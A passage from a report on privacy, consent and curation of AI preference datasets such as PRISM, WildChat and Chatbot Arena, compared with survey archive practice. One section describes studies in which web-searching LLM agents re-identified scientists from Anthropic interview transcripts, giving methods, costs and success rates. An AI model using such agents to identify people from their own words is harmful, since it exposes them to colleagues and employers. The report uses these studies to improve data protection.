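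The proposal comes too late for PRISM itself, because anyone who has the published file could use the ratings to match it to a new version. The team has also committed to no further updates except deletions. A new dataset could adopt the split before its first release.

### What DICES and Community Alignment released

Two other datasets include much less detail about their raters. One is DICES, which comes from a team led by Google and has two parts. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the part in which 123 raters in the United States judged whether a chatbot had responded safely in 350 conversations that other people had written. Every judgement carries the rater's code, gender, age group and ethnic group.

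| | PRISM | DICES, 350 conversations | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 123 | 3,603 |
| Countries of residence | 37 | 1 | 5 |
| Age | Six bands | Three generations | One of three traits used to balance samples |
| Ethnicity | Own words and groups | Five groups | One of three traits used to balance samples |
| Raters' own writing | Conversations, feedback and a description of themselves | Almost none | Conversations, and explanations for 44% of judgements |

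Aroyo and colleagues used broad groups in DICES mainly to recruit faster, simplify the analysis and have enough people in each group for statistical power, rather than to protect privacy. Broad groups also help protect privacy, because a group of one is as easy to identify as it is useless for comparison. But two genders, five ethnic groups and three generations still make 30 combinations, with about four raters each on average, and some combinations probably have only one.

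An outsider would still struggle to identify that rater, since millions of Americans share the same three traits. A colleague who knew who the project's raters were might succeed. DICES also time-stamps each response, which would help the colleague as PRISM's finishing times would.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues recruited an average of about 720 raters per country, all in countries with tens of millions of adults or more. A rater who is unique in the sample on age, gender and ethnicity is therefore very unlikely to be unique in the population. The written explanations are a greater risk, because they accumulate over each rater's many comparisons.

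Dataset documentation can also describe raters only as a group. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) extends Croissant, a format for describing datasets to software, with a field for raters' demographics, and uses DICES as an example. Because the field covers the dataset as a whole, a user could learn from it that a dataset has few older raters, but not whether those raters preferred different answers.

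### The codebook that identified a college

Documentation can undo the protection of the data it describes. In September 2008, sociologists at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, released "Tastes, Ties, and Time", a dataset built from the Facebook profiles of almost an entire year group at an unnamed American college. They had replaced the students' names with codes and held back details of their favourite books, films and music. Users had to agree to terms before downloading the data from a repository at Harvard, but anyone could read the codebook.

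Michael Zimmer, a scholar of information ethics, identified the college within days without opening the data, as he recounted in a 2010 article. The codebook described a private, coeducational college whose class of 2009 began with 1,640 students, and the project's public materials placed it in New England. Seven colleges fit that description, and the distinctive names of the majors pointed to Harvard. The codebook also listed how many students came from each home state, and several states had only one.

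Once the college was known, fellow students could have recognised some of these people and learned about their friendships and housing. The researchers took the dataset offline that October. Zimmer did not try to identify any students, so nobody knows how many he could have found.

The repository had a form of graded access, but it protected only the data files. Most of what an analyst needs from a codebook, such as question wording and codes for missing values, would not have revealed anyone's identity. Exact totals and rare categories caused the problem. PRISM's documentation has the same weakness because its tables give the number of participants and eligible workers for every country. An archive that reviews a codebook before publication can merge the small counts in the open version and keep the full version with the restricted data.

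### Who loses when access is restricted

Anyone can download PRISM, but applying for a controlled file can take weeks or months and often requires a signature from a university. That shuts out independent researchers and small companies, and makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Argilla found the scoring error in UltraFeedback by sorting a file it could download without applying. It had no particular suspicion beforehand to cite in an application.

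Outsiders might want to check how the PRISM team grouped participants by ethnicity and religion. The team first had GPT-4 Turbo sort participants' descriptions of their ethnicity, and found that it classed people who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then reviewed the labels by hand, agreeing on 94% of cases for ethnicity and 96% for religion before they discussed the rest. Other researchers need to see participants' words to judge these decisions, but they do not need to know who wrote them. The team could publish a separate list of the entries and their assigned groups, leaving out participant codes and any entry that could identify someone by itself.

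The objection to restricting a whole dataset is strong, but it is much weaker if only the most detailed columns are restricted. Kirk and colleagues' case studies group people into broad categories of gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion. Registered users could repeat most of that work. Registration can be quick, since Hugging Face lets dataset owners require users to log in and accept terms before downloading, and approval can be automatic.

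Some research does need the finer columns. Kirk and colleagues warn that their broadest "other" category combines Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants, which makes little sense for many questions. But PRISM has only 8 Indigenous and 14 Middle Eastern participants, so even with full access, a researcher could learn very little about either group's preferences.

Training is harder to fit into this system than analysis. Secure environments suit researchers who want to take out a table or a chart, which staff can check by eye. A reward model trained on restricted columns may have memorised some of the records, and staff have no comparable way to check its millions or billions of parameters. An archive would probably have to refuse to release the model, so developers could train only on the open and registered columns. With PRISM, they would lose the country of birth column, among others.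 In that column, 23 countries have one participant each, so a model could learn almost nothing reliable about those countries from it.

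## Anthropic Interviewer: identifying people from their own words

Restricting PRISM's demographic columns does not protect a participant who mentions the same facts in a conversation. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from 1,250 interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic Interviewer, a version of the chatbot Claude, conducted the interviews. By February 2026, two studies had traced some of them to particular scientists or their publications. Preference datasets contain similar text, including the prompts people write, their descriptions of themselves and their reasons for preferring a response, although the transcripts are not themselves a preference dataset because nobody in them chose between AI responses.

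### What Anthropic released

Anthropic (2025) recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists, all through websites for paid online work. Claude talked with each of them for 10 to 15 minutes about how they used AI in their jobs, following a plan but adapting its questions to the answers. Anthropic published the transcripts on Hugging Face after removing some details, and states that all participants had consented to publication.

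The interviewer first asked scientists to describe a recent research project, from the initial idea to the final output. This is a sensible way to learn where AI fits into research, but the final output is often a publication that describes the same project in detail and names the scientist. An office assistant's account of a working day usually has no matching public record.

### Matching transcripts to publications

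In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026), a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tested whether language models with web search could find the publications that scientists mentioned in their interviews. Of the 125 scientists' transcripts, 24 mentioned published work, and Li matched six of these to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li checked the matches by comparing each transcript with the publication, including the methods, timeline and team make-up. She did not count a seventh case, in which the model's confidence was just as high but the paper was probably still under review. She thinks a match is likely once that paper appears.

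A match to a publication does not always identify the person. If a paper has five authors, any of them might be the interviewee, although other details in the transcript may rule some out. Some of Li's matches were to theses or dissertations, which have one author, so the match identifies the interviewee. A co-author who reads the transcript can narrow the candidates further than a stranger can, and if the paper has only two authors, will know who gave the interview. This matters because some of the scientists criticised their colleagues, doubted their own technical skills, or described uses of AI that might break the rules of a journal or an employer.

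*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test on 33 of the same transcripts, in which scientists talked about their past research. The system named a person in 11 cases and refused or gave no answer in the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected the other two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile.

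| | Li | Lermen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts tried, out of 125 | 24 | 33 |
| What counts as a match | A specific publication | A named scientist |
| Matches judged correct | 6 | 9 |
| Share of transcripts tried | 25% | 27% |
| Share of all 125 | 5% | 7% |
| Cost per attempt | Under $0.50 | $1 to $4 |

Lermen and colleagues write that they found 50% more matches than Li. Most of the difference comes from their having tried more transcripts, since the two success rates are nearly the same. They also say Li found six identities, but Li claimed six publications, only some of which point to one person.

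Nine correct names out of 11 is a precision of 82%. With so few names, the true precision could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Nobody asked the scientists whether the names were right, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully verify them. The 22 people without a name are not necessarily safe either, because a less cautious model might have identified them where this one refused.

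The team could check the system's answers more reliably in a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After the team removed the links and other direct identifiers, the system named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, a precision of 90%. People who publicly link their accounts probably write more freely about themselves, so most pseudonymous users would be harder to identify. Still, the result makes a precision of around 80% on the interviews believable.

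Neither study covers the other 1,125 transcripts. Nearly half of the creative participants were writers, and a novelist who describes a published novel is about as easy to identify as a scientist who describes a paper. Most of the general workforce would probably be harder to identify.

### Did participants agree to be identifiable?

Li wrote to Anthropic on 5 December, the day after the release, and attached examples. She asked the company to take the dataset down, or at least hide it temporarily. She also asked it to explain the risk to participants and seek their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts. It had also advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

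Anthropic then edited the dataset's README to clarify that the consent covered raw transcripts. Li reports no further action as of 8 January 2026. A spokesperson later defended the release in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, saying that participants knew their answers would be public and that Anthropic had not attributed any answer to an individual. The spokesperson added that the company follows rigorous procedures "in standard research contexts where anonymization is expected".

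Anthropic's position is strong if participants understood that strangers might work out who they were. But people can agree to publication without agreeing to be identifiable, and the full consent process is not public. The script for the general workforce told people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic kept to those words by attaching no names, but a participant could easily have taken them to mean that nobody would find out who they were.

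A scientist could hardly follow the advice to leave out identifying information while describing a recent project from start to finish, and Claude's follow-up questions drew out more detail. Li told Northeastern University that people reveal themselves to an AI interviewer gradually and may not realise how much they have said in total.

Seeking consent again would have done more to settle the dispute than Li's other request, hiding the dataset. Hiding it would have stopped new downloads but not recalled existing copies. Asking participants again would have shown who objected, so Anthropic could have removed only their transcripts, though it would have had to decide what to do about people who never replied.

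### Anthropic's later interviews

Anthropic has since been more cautious about what it publishes. Also in December 2025, it interviewed 80,508 Claude users for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Staff removed identifying details before a small team analysed the responses, then checked the selected quotes again by hand. On the day it released the 1,250 transcripts, Anthropic had already announced that it would publish only anonymised responses, so Li's letter did not prompt that plan.

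The rules changed again in 2026. For interviews from 23 March onwards, Anthropic may publish de-identified responses, or share responses with outside researchers and journalists, if participants' choices during the session allow it. In a monthly survey announced in April, Anthropic (2026) promises to include de-identified responses in its findings only from people who opt in. This resolves part of Li's objection, since participants now decide separately about publication.

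In *Introduction to anonymisation techniques for social sciences research data*, training material from the UK Data Service, Haaker (2025) calls data "de-identified" if it has no direct identifiers such as names and addresses. She warns that such data remains identifiable, and reserves "anonymised" for data where the risk of identification is negligible. By her definition, the scientists' transcripts were de-identified too. If Anthropic uses the word in the same sense, a scientist who opts in today takes a similar risk.

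### How archives treat transcripts

Archives have long known that interviews are harder to anonymise than tables. Haaker describes three protections that archives use together: consent, anonymisation and access control. Language models that can search the web weaken some of these much more than others.

Anonymisation is the worst affected. UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data* warns that removing names is rarely enough, because a reader can identify someone by combining a job, a place and a life event. The guide calls this "jigsaw identification". An editor therefore replaces revealing details with broader descriptions. The table condenses the guide's example of someone talking about a first job.

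| Detail in the interview | Too little editing | Balanced | Too much editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer, Arronal | [name] | [a local company] | X |
| A home in Norwich | Norwich | [city in Eastern England] | X |
| A colleague, Julie | Julie | [colleague 2] | X |
| Julie's husband and son | Both names | No names | X |

The UK Data Service's *Anonymising qualitative data* recommends marking each replacement in brackets and listing all of them in an anonymisation log. The log helps a team use the same pseudonym in a follow-up interview years later. Because someone could use it to reverse the anonymisation, the team has to store it separately from the edited files. The guide also recommends keeping an unedited version for preservation.

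These edits still help people who have little about them online, because "a local company" fits many more people than "Arronal" does. They help much less when the subject of the interview is public. Li found that at least some of the details Anthropic had redacted were easy to recover. An editor could protect the scientists only by concealing what they had worked on, which would remove much of what makes the interviews useful. K-anonymity does not solve this problem, because free text has no fixed columns in which to count matching values. Lermen and colleagues see some promise in having language models edit the text, but note that some clues remain even then.

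Consent works better, provided that it covers identification. The closest precedent for Anthropic's interviews is *Pioneers of Social Research*, a collection of 43 life-story interviews with well-known social researchers. Readers could easily have identified them from the projects they discussed, so the team asked for explicit permission to archive the interviews with the names left in. Haaker notes that the participants were unusually well informed because they did research themselves. Even so, an interviewee's permission does not cover the people they talk about, and the editors looked for passages about closed court cases or other people's health, and for anything that might be libellous or damage a reputation.

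By this standard, Anthropic was entitled to publish identifiable transcripts if it had told participants plainly that they would be identifiable. The UK Data Service allows open access to personal data when people have agreed to share it in that form. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic did not give participants a clear choice between being named and staying anonymous. The Qualitative Data Repository (QDR) at Syracuse University provides template wording for consent forms, according to MIT Libraries' *QDR at MIT*. Interview consent forms should now also warn people that AI tools may be able to identify them from what they describe, and that the risk may grow after publication.

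### Embargoes and restricted access

An embargo keeps data closed for a fixed period. It can help when the harm fades with time, for instance because an interviewee has left the employer they criticised. But it may also delay release until interviewees are easier to identify. Li points out that more of the scientists will become identifiable as their papers appear and models improve. In the case she did not count, a two-year embargo might have lifted just after the publication that revealed the interviewee.

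Restricting access protects speakers only if it keeps their transcripts away from tools that could identify them. Under QDR's *Data Access Policy*, any registered user can download most collections, but must agree not to identify people, republish the data or use it commercially. This agreement deters honest researchers and gives the archive grounds to act against others, but it cannot stop someone from pasting a transcript into a chatbot. QDR imposes further requirements for sensitive data. In a secure environment such as the UK Data Service's SecureLab, the archive can block outside software, so protection no longer depends on how well an editor disguised the speaker.

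Anthropic used a stricter version of this idea for a different kind of data. In 2026 it let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each without seeing any of them. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only summaries and counts. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company assumed that an attacker would have the most capable AI models. Before publication, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users, and they did not identify anyone.

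Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could compare the summaries with the conversations. It withheld the results of one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Developers also cannot train a reward model on summaries, because training needs the responses themselves.

### Free text in preference datasets

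Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues tested a preference dataset, and most raters are probably harder to identify than scientists who describe their own papers. PRISM's participants averaged fewer than six conversations each, and many of the topics would reveal little about them. But rater codes let a reader combine everything one person wrote, and Community Alignment's raters averaged nearly 30 explanations each. One explanation might mention that the rater is a nurse, another a small town and a third a daughter's illness, and these details together might identify someone whom no single one would.

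Matches like Li's depended on what people said about their work, so a search for phone numbers and email addresses, like the PRISM team's, would not have prevented them. A developer needs to treat each kind of text according to how people will use it.

Self-descriptions are the easiest to restrict, because a developer can train an ordinary reward model without them, although researchers who study differences between people need them. Explanations are more useful in training because they can show why a rater rejected a response. For prompts that many people judged, a team could publish the explanations in a separate file without rater codes, so that readers could not easily combine one person's remarks. Researchers would then need restricted access to study whether the same person gives consistent reasons.

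Prompts are the hardest part to anonymise, because a judgement means little without the request behind it. The archives replace identifying details with bracketed descriptions, a method designed for people reading interviews. In a preference dataset, the responses often repeat the detail. Suppose a rater asks for a good restaurant in Norwich. If an editor changes only the prompt to "[city in Eastern England]", the responses still reveal the city. If the editor changes Norwich to Leeds throughout, the restaurants are in the wrong place, and a choice that rewarded accuracy no longer makes sense. It would often be better to leave the conversation out of the open file and give users a log of how many conversations were omitted and why, without the identifying details.

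Developers can avoid some of this work by collecting less. The UK Data Service advises researchers not to gather revealing information unless they need it. Raters have less opportunity to describe their own lives when the developer supplies the prompts, as with Community Alignment's shared prompts. But the dataset then no longer shows what people would have chosen to ask, and showing this was one of PRISM's main purposes.

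A developer can also test the text before release. Archives already do this with what Haaker calls "friendly intruders", people who know about as much as a typical user and try to identify someone in the data. Lermen and colleagues suggest checking whether AI agents could do the same. At their price of $1 to $4 a person, testing all 1,396 PRISM participants who had conversations would cost about $1,400 to $5,600. The test would need its own ethical approval, because it identifies real people if it succeeds. The PRISM team recruited people by worker ID rather than by name, so it might be unable to tell which guesses were right. In that case, it would have to treat every confident guess as a reason to restrict the text. Someone the test failed to identify could still become identifiable to a later model.

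## Chatbot Arena, WildChat and PRISM's consent form: what contributors agreed to

Consent scope means the uses, users and time span that participants agreed to when they gave their data. The dispute over Anthropic's interviews was about whether people had agreed to be identifiable. Preference data also raises the question of whether people who chatted with a model or rated its answers agreed to let companies train products on the resulting data.

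Chatbot Arena relied on its website's terms of use, WildChat on a notice shown to people before they got free access to ChatGPT, and PRISM on a consent form approved by an ethics committee. PRISM's form explains the study clearly but never mentions training AI systems, which the dataset's terms allow.

### Three ways to obtain agreement

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) introduced a dataset of a million conversations that 210,479 people had on the Chatbot Arena website between April and August 2023. The dataset omits the votes that make Chatbot Arena a source of preference data. *WildChat* (2024) introduced a similar dataset of conversations with OpenAI's models, also without votes.

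| | Chatbot Arena, 2023 | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What contributors got | Free use of 25 models | Free use of ChatGPT | £9 an hour |
| How they agreed | Accepted the website's terms of use | Accepted an agreement, then a second message | Ticked a box below a consent form |
| What the dataset's licence lets others do | Research and commercial development, but no passing on of the data | Any use, with credit | Any use of participants' words, with credit. Only non-commercial use of the models' responses |

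The licence matters because people who download a dataset rarely see the consent terms its contributors saw. According to a summary in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), the licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids users to identify anyone or to disclose the data to third parties. Yet anyone can search the conversations with *WildVis* (2024), a public tool that covers this dataset and WildChat. Its makers may have had permission, but people who use it to read the conversations may never have accepted the licence.

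### Chatbot Arena then and now

In 2023, visitors to Chatbot Arena had to accept the terms before they could chat, and the researchers who ran the site treated this as consent to release the conversations. They tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them.

The company Arena Intelligence now runs the site. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users own what they write but give the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to publish it, adapt it, pass it on and earn money from it. Model providers may also use it to improve their products. Browsing the site counts as accepting the terms. Anyone who reads them will learn that companies may train on their prompts, but few visitors are likely to do so.

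Arena lets model providers test several versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels (Arena, 2026). It normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each version and then shares the results privately with the provider. A company that tests many versions therefore learns more about the tastes of Arena's visitors than one that tests a single version. Arena also shares conversations with providers for "private evaluations".

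Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows providers to use prompts, votes and other personal information to develop their products, and advises users to read each provider's policy. Users can't follow that advice during an anonymous battle because they don't know whose models are answering them.

Arena's statements about privacy have also conflicted. In January 2026 LMArena, as the site was then called, told users in its FAQ, "We never share any personal information, just the conversation and votes." But under the privacy policy in force since December 2025, the company may publish data that includes personal information, and it warns users that others may copy that data. Sharing conversations also made the FAQ's promise hard to keep, because people put personal information into them.

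Arena's 2026 terms make the licence to users' content irrevocable, although its privacy policy describes extra rights for people in Europe and some US states. Those rights may help users in dealing with Arena, but they are unlikely to help much with people who already have copies of a public research dataset.

### WildChat: two confirmations and personal details anyway

People who opened WildChat's free chatbot first saw an agreement headed "User Consent for Data Collection, Use, and Sharing". After accepting it, they had to acknowledge a second message before they could type anything. These two steps are much harder to overlook than a website's terms. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the service needed no login and lacked the usual limits on use, which gave people a good reason to click through.

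WildChat's team ran software over the text to remove names, email addresses and similar details. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people reveal to chatbots, still found "deeply personal self-disclosures" in the data. It reports that its researchers alerted the WildChat team before publishing the study, and that the team then took steps to remove more. Two confirmations are good evidence that people agreed to publication, but weaker evidence that they still had it in mind several messages later, when they described an illness or a marriage.

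The dataset also includes a scrambled version of each user's IP address, which stays the same as long as the address does. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these codes, with users' country and state, to link conversations in a later, larger version of WildChat. After cleaning, that version had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 each. Most addresses therefore reveal little, but a heavy user's address can connect many conversations. The links are unreliable, since a household may share one address and a phone may use several.

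WildChat data has been used for a purpose far removed from the activity its users agreed to. They chatted with a bot but did not rate its replies. *WildFeedback* (2024) later used a GPT model to find messages in which users seemed satisfied or dissatisfied, as a source of preference data for training. When the model flagged dissatisfaction, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only about half of the cases. A user who typed an irritated correction could therefore supply a rating without knowing it. WildChat's licence permits this use, along with almost any other that gives credit.

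Collecting no account details protects users but makes withdrawal difficult, because people cannot easily show which conversations are theirs. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that instead gives each contributor an anonymous ID. Contributors can ask the team to remove one or all of their conversations at any time, though the terms warn that someone has very likely already saved an old copy.

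### "Research purposes" and PRISM's licence

PRISM's participants read that the study aimed to understand people's preferences about AI language models, and that the team would use their data for "research purposes" and release it publicly "for future research". The consent form also mentioned journals, conferences, a doctoral thesis and reports for external organisations.

The dataset's terms of use, which Kirk and colleagues wrote for people who download PRISM, permit more. Users may "develop or evaluate artificial intelligence, including Large Language Models". The team describes academic research as the primary purpose but does not forbid other development. Participants' words are under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use them commercially with credit, while the chatbots' responses are under a non-commercial one, probably because the companies behind the models set their own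 conditions.

A reward model is trained on the responses, so a company that trained one on PRISM for a product would probably break the non-commercial condition on model responses. The same company could freely use participants' prompts or their written instructions for an ideal chatbot. The licence covers human-written texts and model responses but does not mention the numerical ratings.

There is a reasonable case that participants agreed to AI development. Building and testing models is ordinary research in this field, and the form disclosed that the data would go into an open repository. In European data protection law, "scientific research" is also broad enough to include privately funded technological development. But the form described a study of people's opinions, and a participant could easily have read it without imagining a commercial chatbot trained on their words. The wording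 fits an academic training experiment well, and much better than it fits a company's product. One more sentence about commercial use would have removed the doubt.

A second mismatch is harder to explain away. The form lists two kinds of data that could identify a participant: demographic information, such as age, nationality and religion, and "short self-written survey answers". Later in the form, the team promises to remove identifying information before sharing the data, but the public file contains both kinds. The team presumably meant that it would remove names and contact details, and the form does call the released data "pseudo-anonymised". Many participants would not know that this means replacing names with codes and leaving much of the rest in place.

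### Fourteen days, thirty days and no updates

Under the consent form, participants had 14 days after submitting their data to withdraw it. Collection ended on 22 December 2023, so the last withdrawal period ended on 5 January 2024. The team also promised to delete entries within 30 days of a verified request, with no deadline for making one. In the maintenance statement, the team commits to "no further updates to the dataset following its initial release".

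The first two are compatible, because the later promise only adds to what the form gave participants. But participants read the form, and the promise is in documents for people who use the data. A participant who had second thoughts in February 2024 would have had good reason to think it was too late.

As written, the promise to remove entries contradicts the promise of no updates, because removing an entry changes the file. The team can reconcile the two by treating deletions as an exception, but each deletion needs a new version number because it changes the counts in the codebooks.

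Withdrawal also conflicts with keeping every earlier version of a dataset. PRISM is on GitHub and Hugging Face, where Git would keep a deleted participant's entries in its history. To keep its promise in full, the team would have to erase them from the history too, and then nobody could exactly reproduce an analysis of the original release. The participant's request should come first, and a public note should give the date of the removal and the number of records removed, but nothing about the person.

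Verifying requests may become a problem with time. The team planned to store the raw data for three years after publication. If only the raw data links Prolific's worker IDs to PRISM's codes, the team could not match a request made after that to a record.

Deletion also leaves copyright permissions in place, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. Copyright law still allows people who already have the texts to use them, though privacy law may restrict what they do.

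### What deletion does not change in a model

Deleting a record from a file does not change a model that has already trained on that record. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of records, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. The record's influence is spread through the parameters, so a developer cannot isolate and subtract it. The sure way to remove it is to train the model again without the record.

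The reward formula shows how much one person can matter. Suppose 10 people compare two responses and 6 choose A. The gap between the scores that fits these choices best is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{6}{4} \approx 0.41$$

If one of the six withdraws, the best gap falls to ln(5/4), or about 0.22, but the trained model keeps the old gap until someone retrains it. With 10,000 people and 6,000 votes for A, one withdrawal would move the gap only from 0.4055 to 0.4053. A single rater's influence is therefore negligible in a large group but considerable in a small one, such as the PRISM participants from a country with only a few. A model can also memorise an unusual sentence that barely affects its average behaviour.

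The influence can spread further, because the reward model shapes a chatbot whose responses other developers may collect for their own datasets. Researchers have developed ways to remove data with less computation, for instance by training separate models on separate slices of the data, so that a withdrawal requires retraining only one of them. Developers have to plan for this before training, and PRISM's team cannot require outside developers to do so.

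Surveys have a similar problem, since an archive that deletes a respondent's answers does not recall the articles that used them. The problem is milder because a published average cannot reproduce what one person wrote, as a language model sometimes can.

### How archives carry consent forward

Archives start with the consent form, advising researchers not to promise that only the project team will see the data or that the team will destroy it afterwards, because either promise rules out sharing. Instead, researchers usually ask for broad consent, in which people agree to a range of future research rather than to one named project.

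Critics of broad consent object that nobody can make an informed decision about uses that do not exist yet. A person who agreed to "future research" in 2010 was not thinking of language models. Defenders of broad consent reply that contacting thousands of people before each new project is impractical, and that an institution can judge new uses on their behalf. That defence depends on somebody reviewing those uses, and nobody does this for PRISM, which combined broad consent with an open download.

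The phrase "research purposes" has become a particularly poor guide to what respondents agreed to, because two surveys could use it to mean very different things. Civiqs, an online polling company, promises to use people's information "for research purposes only", but its *Survey Terms of Service* define research to include developing and training AI models. *Generating discussion*, an article in the trade publication Research Live, asks whether consent for "research purposes" is reasonable when a company will reuse the data to build models for other projects.

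After obtaining consent, depositors enter into a contract with the archive. Under the UK Data Service's *Deposit Licence Agreement* (2024), they confirm that they have the necessary consents and choose who may access the data. They can also require the owner's permission for any commercial use.

The archive repeats these limits in its contract with users. The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) says that anyone who wants data that isn't open must register a project and use the data only for that project. A researcher who had obtained preference data to study conversation topics would have to apply again before training a reward model on it. ICPSR's users must not try to identify respondents, and its *Are there restrictions on what people can do with my data?* tells users who identify someone by accident to report it immediately. ICPSR's *Terms of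 Use* for one study allow it to demand the data back from violators and deny them all future access.

If the UK Data Service asks a depositor to agree to new access conditions and hears nothing for 30 days, it may treat the silence as consent. The request goes to the depositor's last known address, so a researcher who has retired or moved could "agree", without seeing the request, to wider access than participants were told to expect. The agreement does not require anyone to ask the participants.

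Withdrawal works better in this system than with an open download, but it is slow. For data that identifies people, the archive passes a participant's request to the organisation responsible for the data and follows that organisation's written instructions. A depositor can end the agreement with six months' notice, and the archive then deletes or returns the data unless the law requires it to keep them. Users typically have access for two to five years and must delete every copy when their project ends. If they comply, personal data that the archive removes today will eventually be gone from users' copies too.

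### What archives allow people to do with AI

Most archives wrote their contracts before researchers began pasting data into chatbots, and some have since added rules about it. ICPSR distinguishes between language models that keep what users enter, models under a contract that forbids keeping it, and models that are under such a contract and also cut off from the internet. The UK Data Service's rules depend on whether the data leaves the researcher's own device.

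| | UK Data Service, July 2026 | ICPSR, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Online tool that may keep or train on the data | Only with written permission | Never |
| Online tool under a contract not to keep the data | Only with written permission | Public-use files, with permission |
| Tool that runs without the internet | Allowed for downloadable data, under the usual licence | Public-use and restricted files, with permission |
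| Data in the archive's secure environment | Data cannot leave it | No language models available |

The UK Data Service says it often grants permission when the risk is low. Its rule is also easier to apply than that of ICPSR (2024), which lists Meta's Llama among the models that keep users' data, even though researchers can download Llama and run it offline.

Both archives are mainly concerned with losing control of copies. ICPSR's terms forbid redistribution, and ICPSR treats giving data to a model that retains it as redistribution to the company that runs the model. The UK Data Service worries that it could not make the company delete the data, and that depositors could lose their copyright. Neither archive cites respondents' lack of consent to AI training as a reason, although the rules do protect respondents from having their data used that way.

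The rules are also less clear when a researcher trains a model on their own computer and then publishes it. The UK Data Service requires users to delete derived datasets, backups and paper copies when a project ends, but its list of what to delete does not include trained models.

Individual surveys add their own conditions. ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data* directs users to the policies of several long-running studies of health and ageing. For one of them, NSHAP, NORC requires case-by-case approval even for AI models cut off from the internet.

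Such layers can produce contradictory advice. The support team of Understanding Society, a large British household survey, told a researcher that the ban on online tools does not cover its public questionnaires. The UK Data Service, which distributes the survey, warns that uploading questionnaires to unapproved tools can damage copyright.

The World Values Survey's conditions do not mention AI. Users have to describe their project, use the files for non-profit purposes and not redistribute them. *World Values Survey (1981-2022). Trend File WVS1-7 Trend File* (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, 2024), the survey's combined file, also rules out commercial use.

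### GlobalOpinionQA: from survey answers to a test for chatbots

Survey data was used in AI evaluation before the archives wrote these rules. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic released GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, it gives the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each answer. The researchers asked a language model the questions and measured how closely its answers matched those of each country. By default, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States and some countries in Europe and South America.

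This use raises few privacy problems. GlobalOpinionQA contains national percentages, which surveys normally publish, and no individual respondent's answers. It does not redistribute the survey files. Respondents who agreed to help describe public opinion in their country would probably recognise the result as something they had agreed to.

The non-profit condition is less straightforward, because Anthropic sells the kind of model that the test evaluates. Publishing a study of whose opinions a model reflects looks like research, regardless of who funds it. Training a commercial chatbot to match the percentages would be much harder to call non-profit use, even though the file would be the same. People who download data from the World Values Survey fill in a form stating their intended use, but a developer who starts from GlobalOpinionQA never does.

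### A consent column for preference data

A project that collects preference data could ask contributors about each use separately and store their answers next to each record. The wording below is an example.

| Subject | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Publication | We would like to put your conversations and ratings on a public website, where anyone can copy them. Do you agree? |
| Research | May researchers use them to study people's opinions and to train experimental AI models? |
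| Products | May companies use them to train AI products that they sell? |
| Withdrawal | You can ask us to delete your records at any time. We cannot delete other people's copies or change models that they have already trained |

The column of consent answers would carry over into derived datasets, as the European Social Survey's edition number does, and developers could filter on it with one line of code. They could still ignore the column, but it would keep them from mistakenly assuming that everyone in an open file agreed to everything.

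Letting contributors refuse commercial training can make the data less representative. If older people refuse more often than younger people do, a product trained on the remaining records will reflect older people's preferences less. Developers could partly correct this with survey weights if enough older people had agreed.

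## ICPSR, the UK Data Service and Hugging Face: who looks after the data

A consent column or a version number helps later users only if someone keeps it correct after the original team stops working on the dataset. Survey archives employ people to do this. On Hugging Face, where developers publish most open preference datasets, whoever uploaded the files is responsible for it.

### Who pays, who decides and who checks

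ICPSR is a consortium of universities and other institutions. The UK Data Service is a public service that five partner organisations run with money from the Economic and Social Research Council, a government funder. Hugging Face is a private company.

| | ICPSR | UK Data Service | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members, and sponsors of particular projects | The research council | Investors and paying customers. Ordinary public datasets are free to host |
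| Who decides | A Council that the members approve | The research council and the partners | The uploader, within the company's rules |
| Who checks deposits | Curators | Curators | Software that looks for malware and leaked passwords. Nobody has to check the labels |
| Who may refuse access | ICPSR, for restricted files | The service or the data's owner, for files that are not open | The uploader, who can also delete the dataset |
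| If the host closes | ICPSR needs a continuity plan to keep its certificate | The research council could pay another host to take over | Nothing obliges the company to find a successor |

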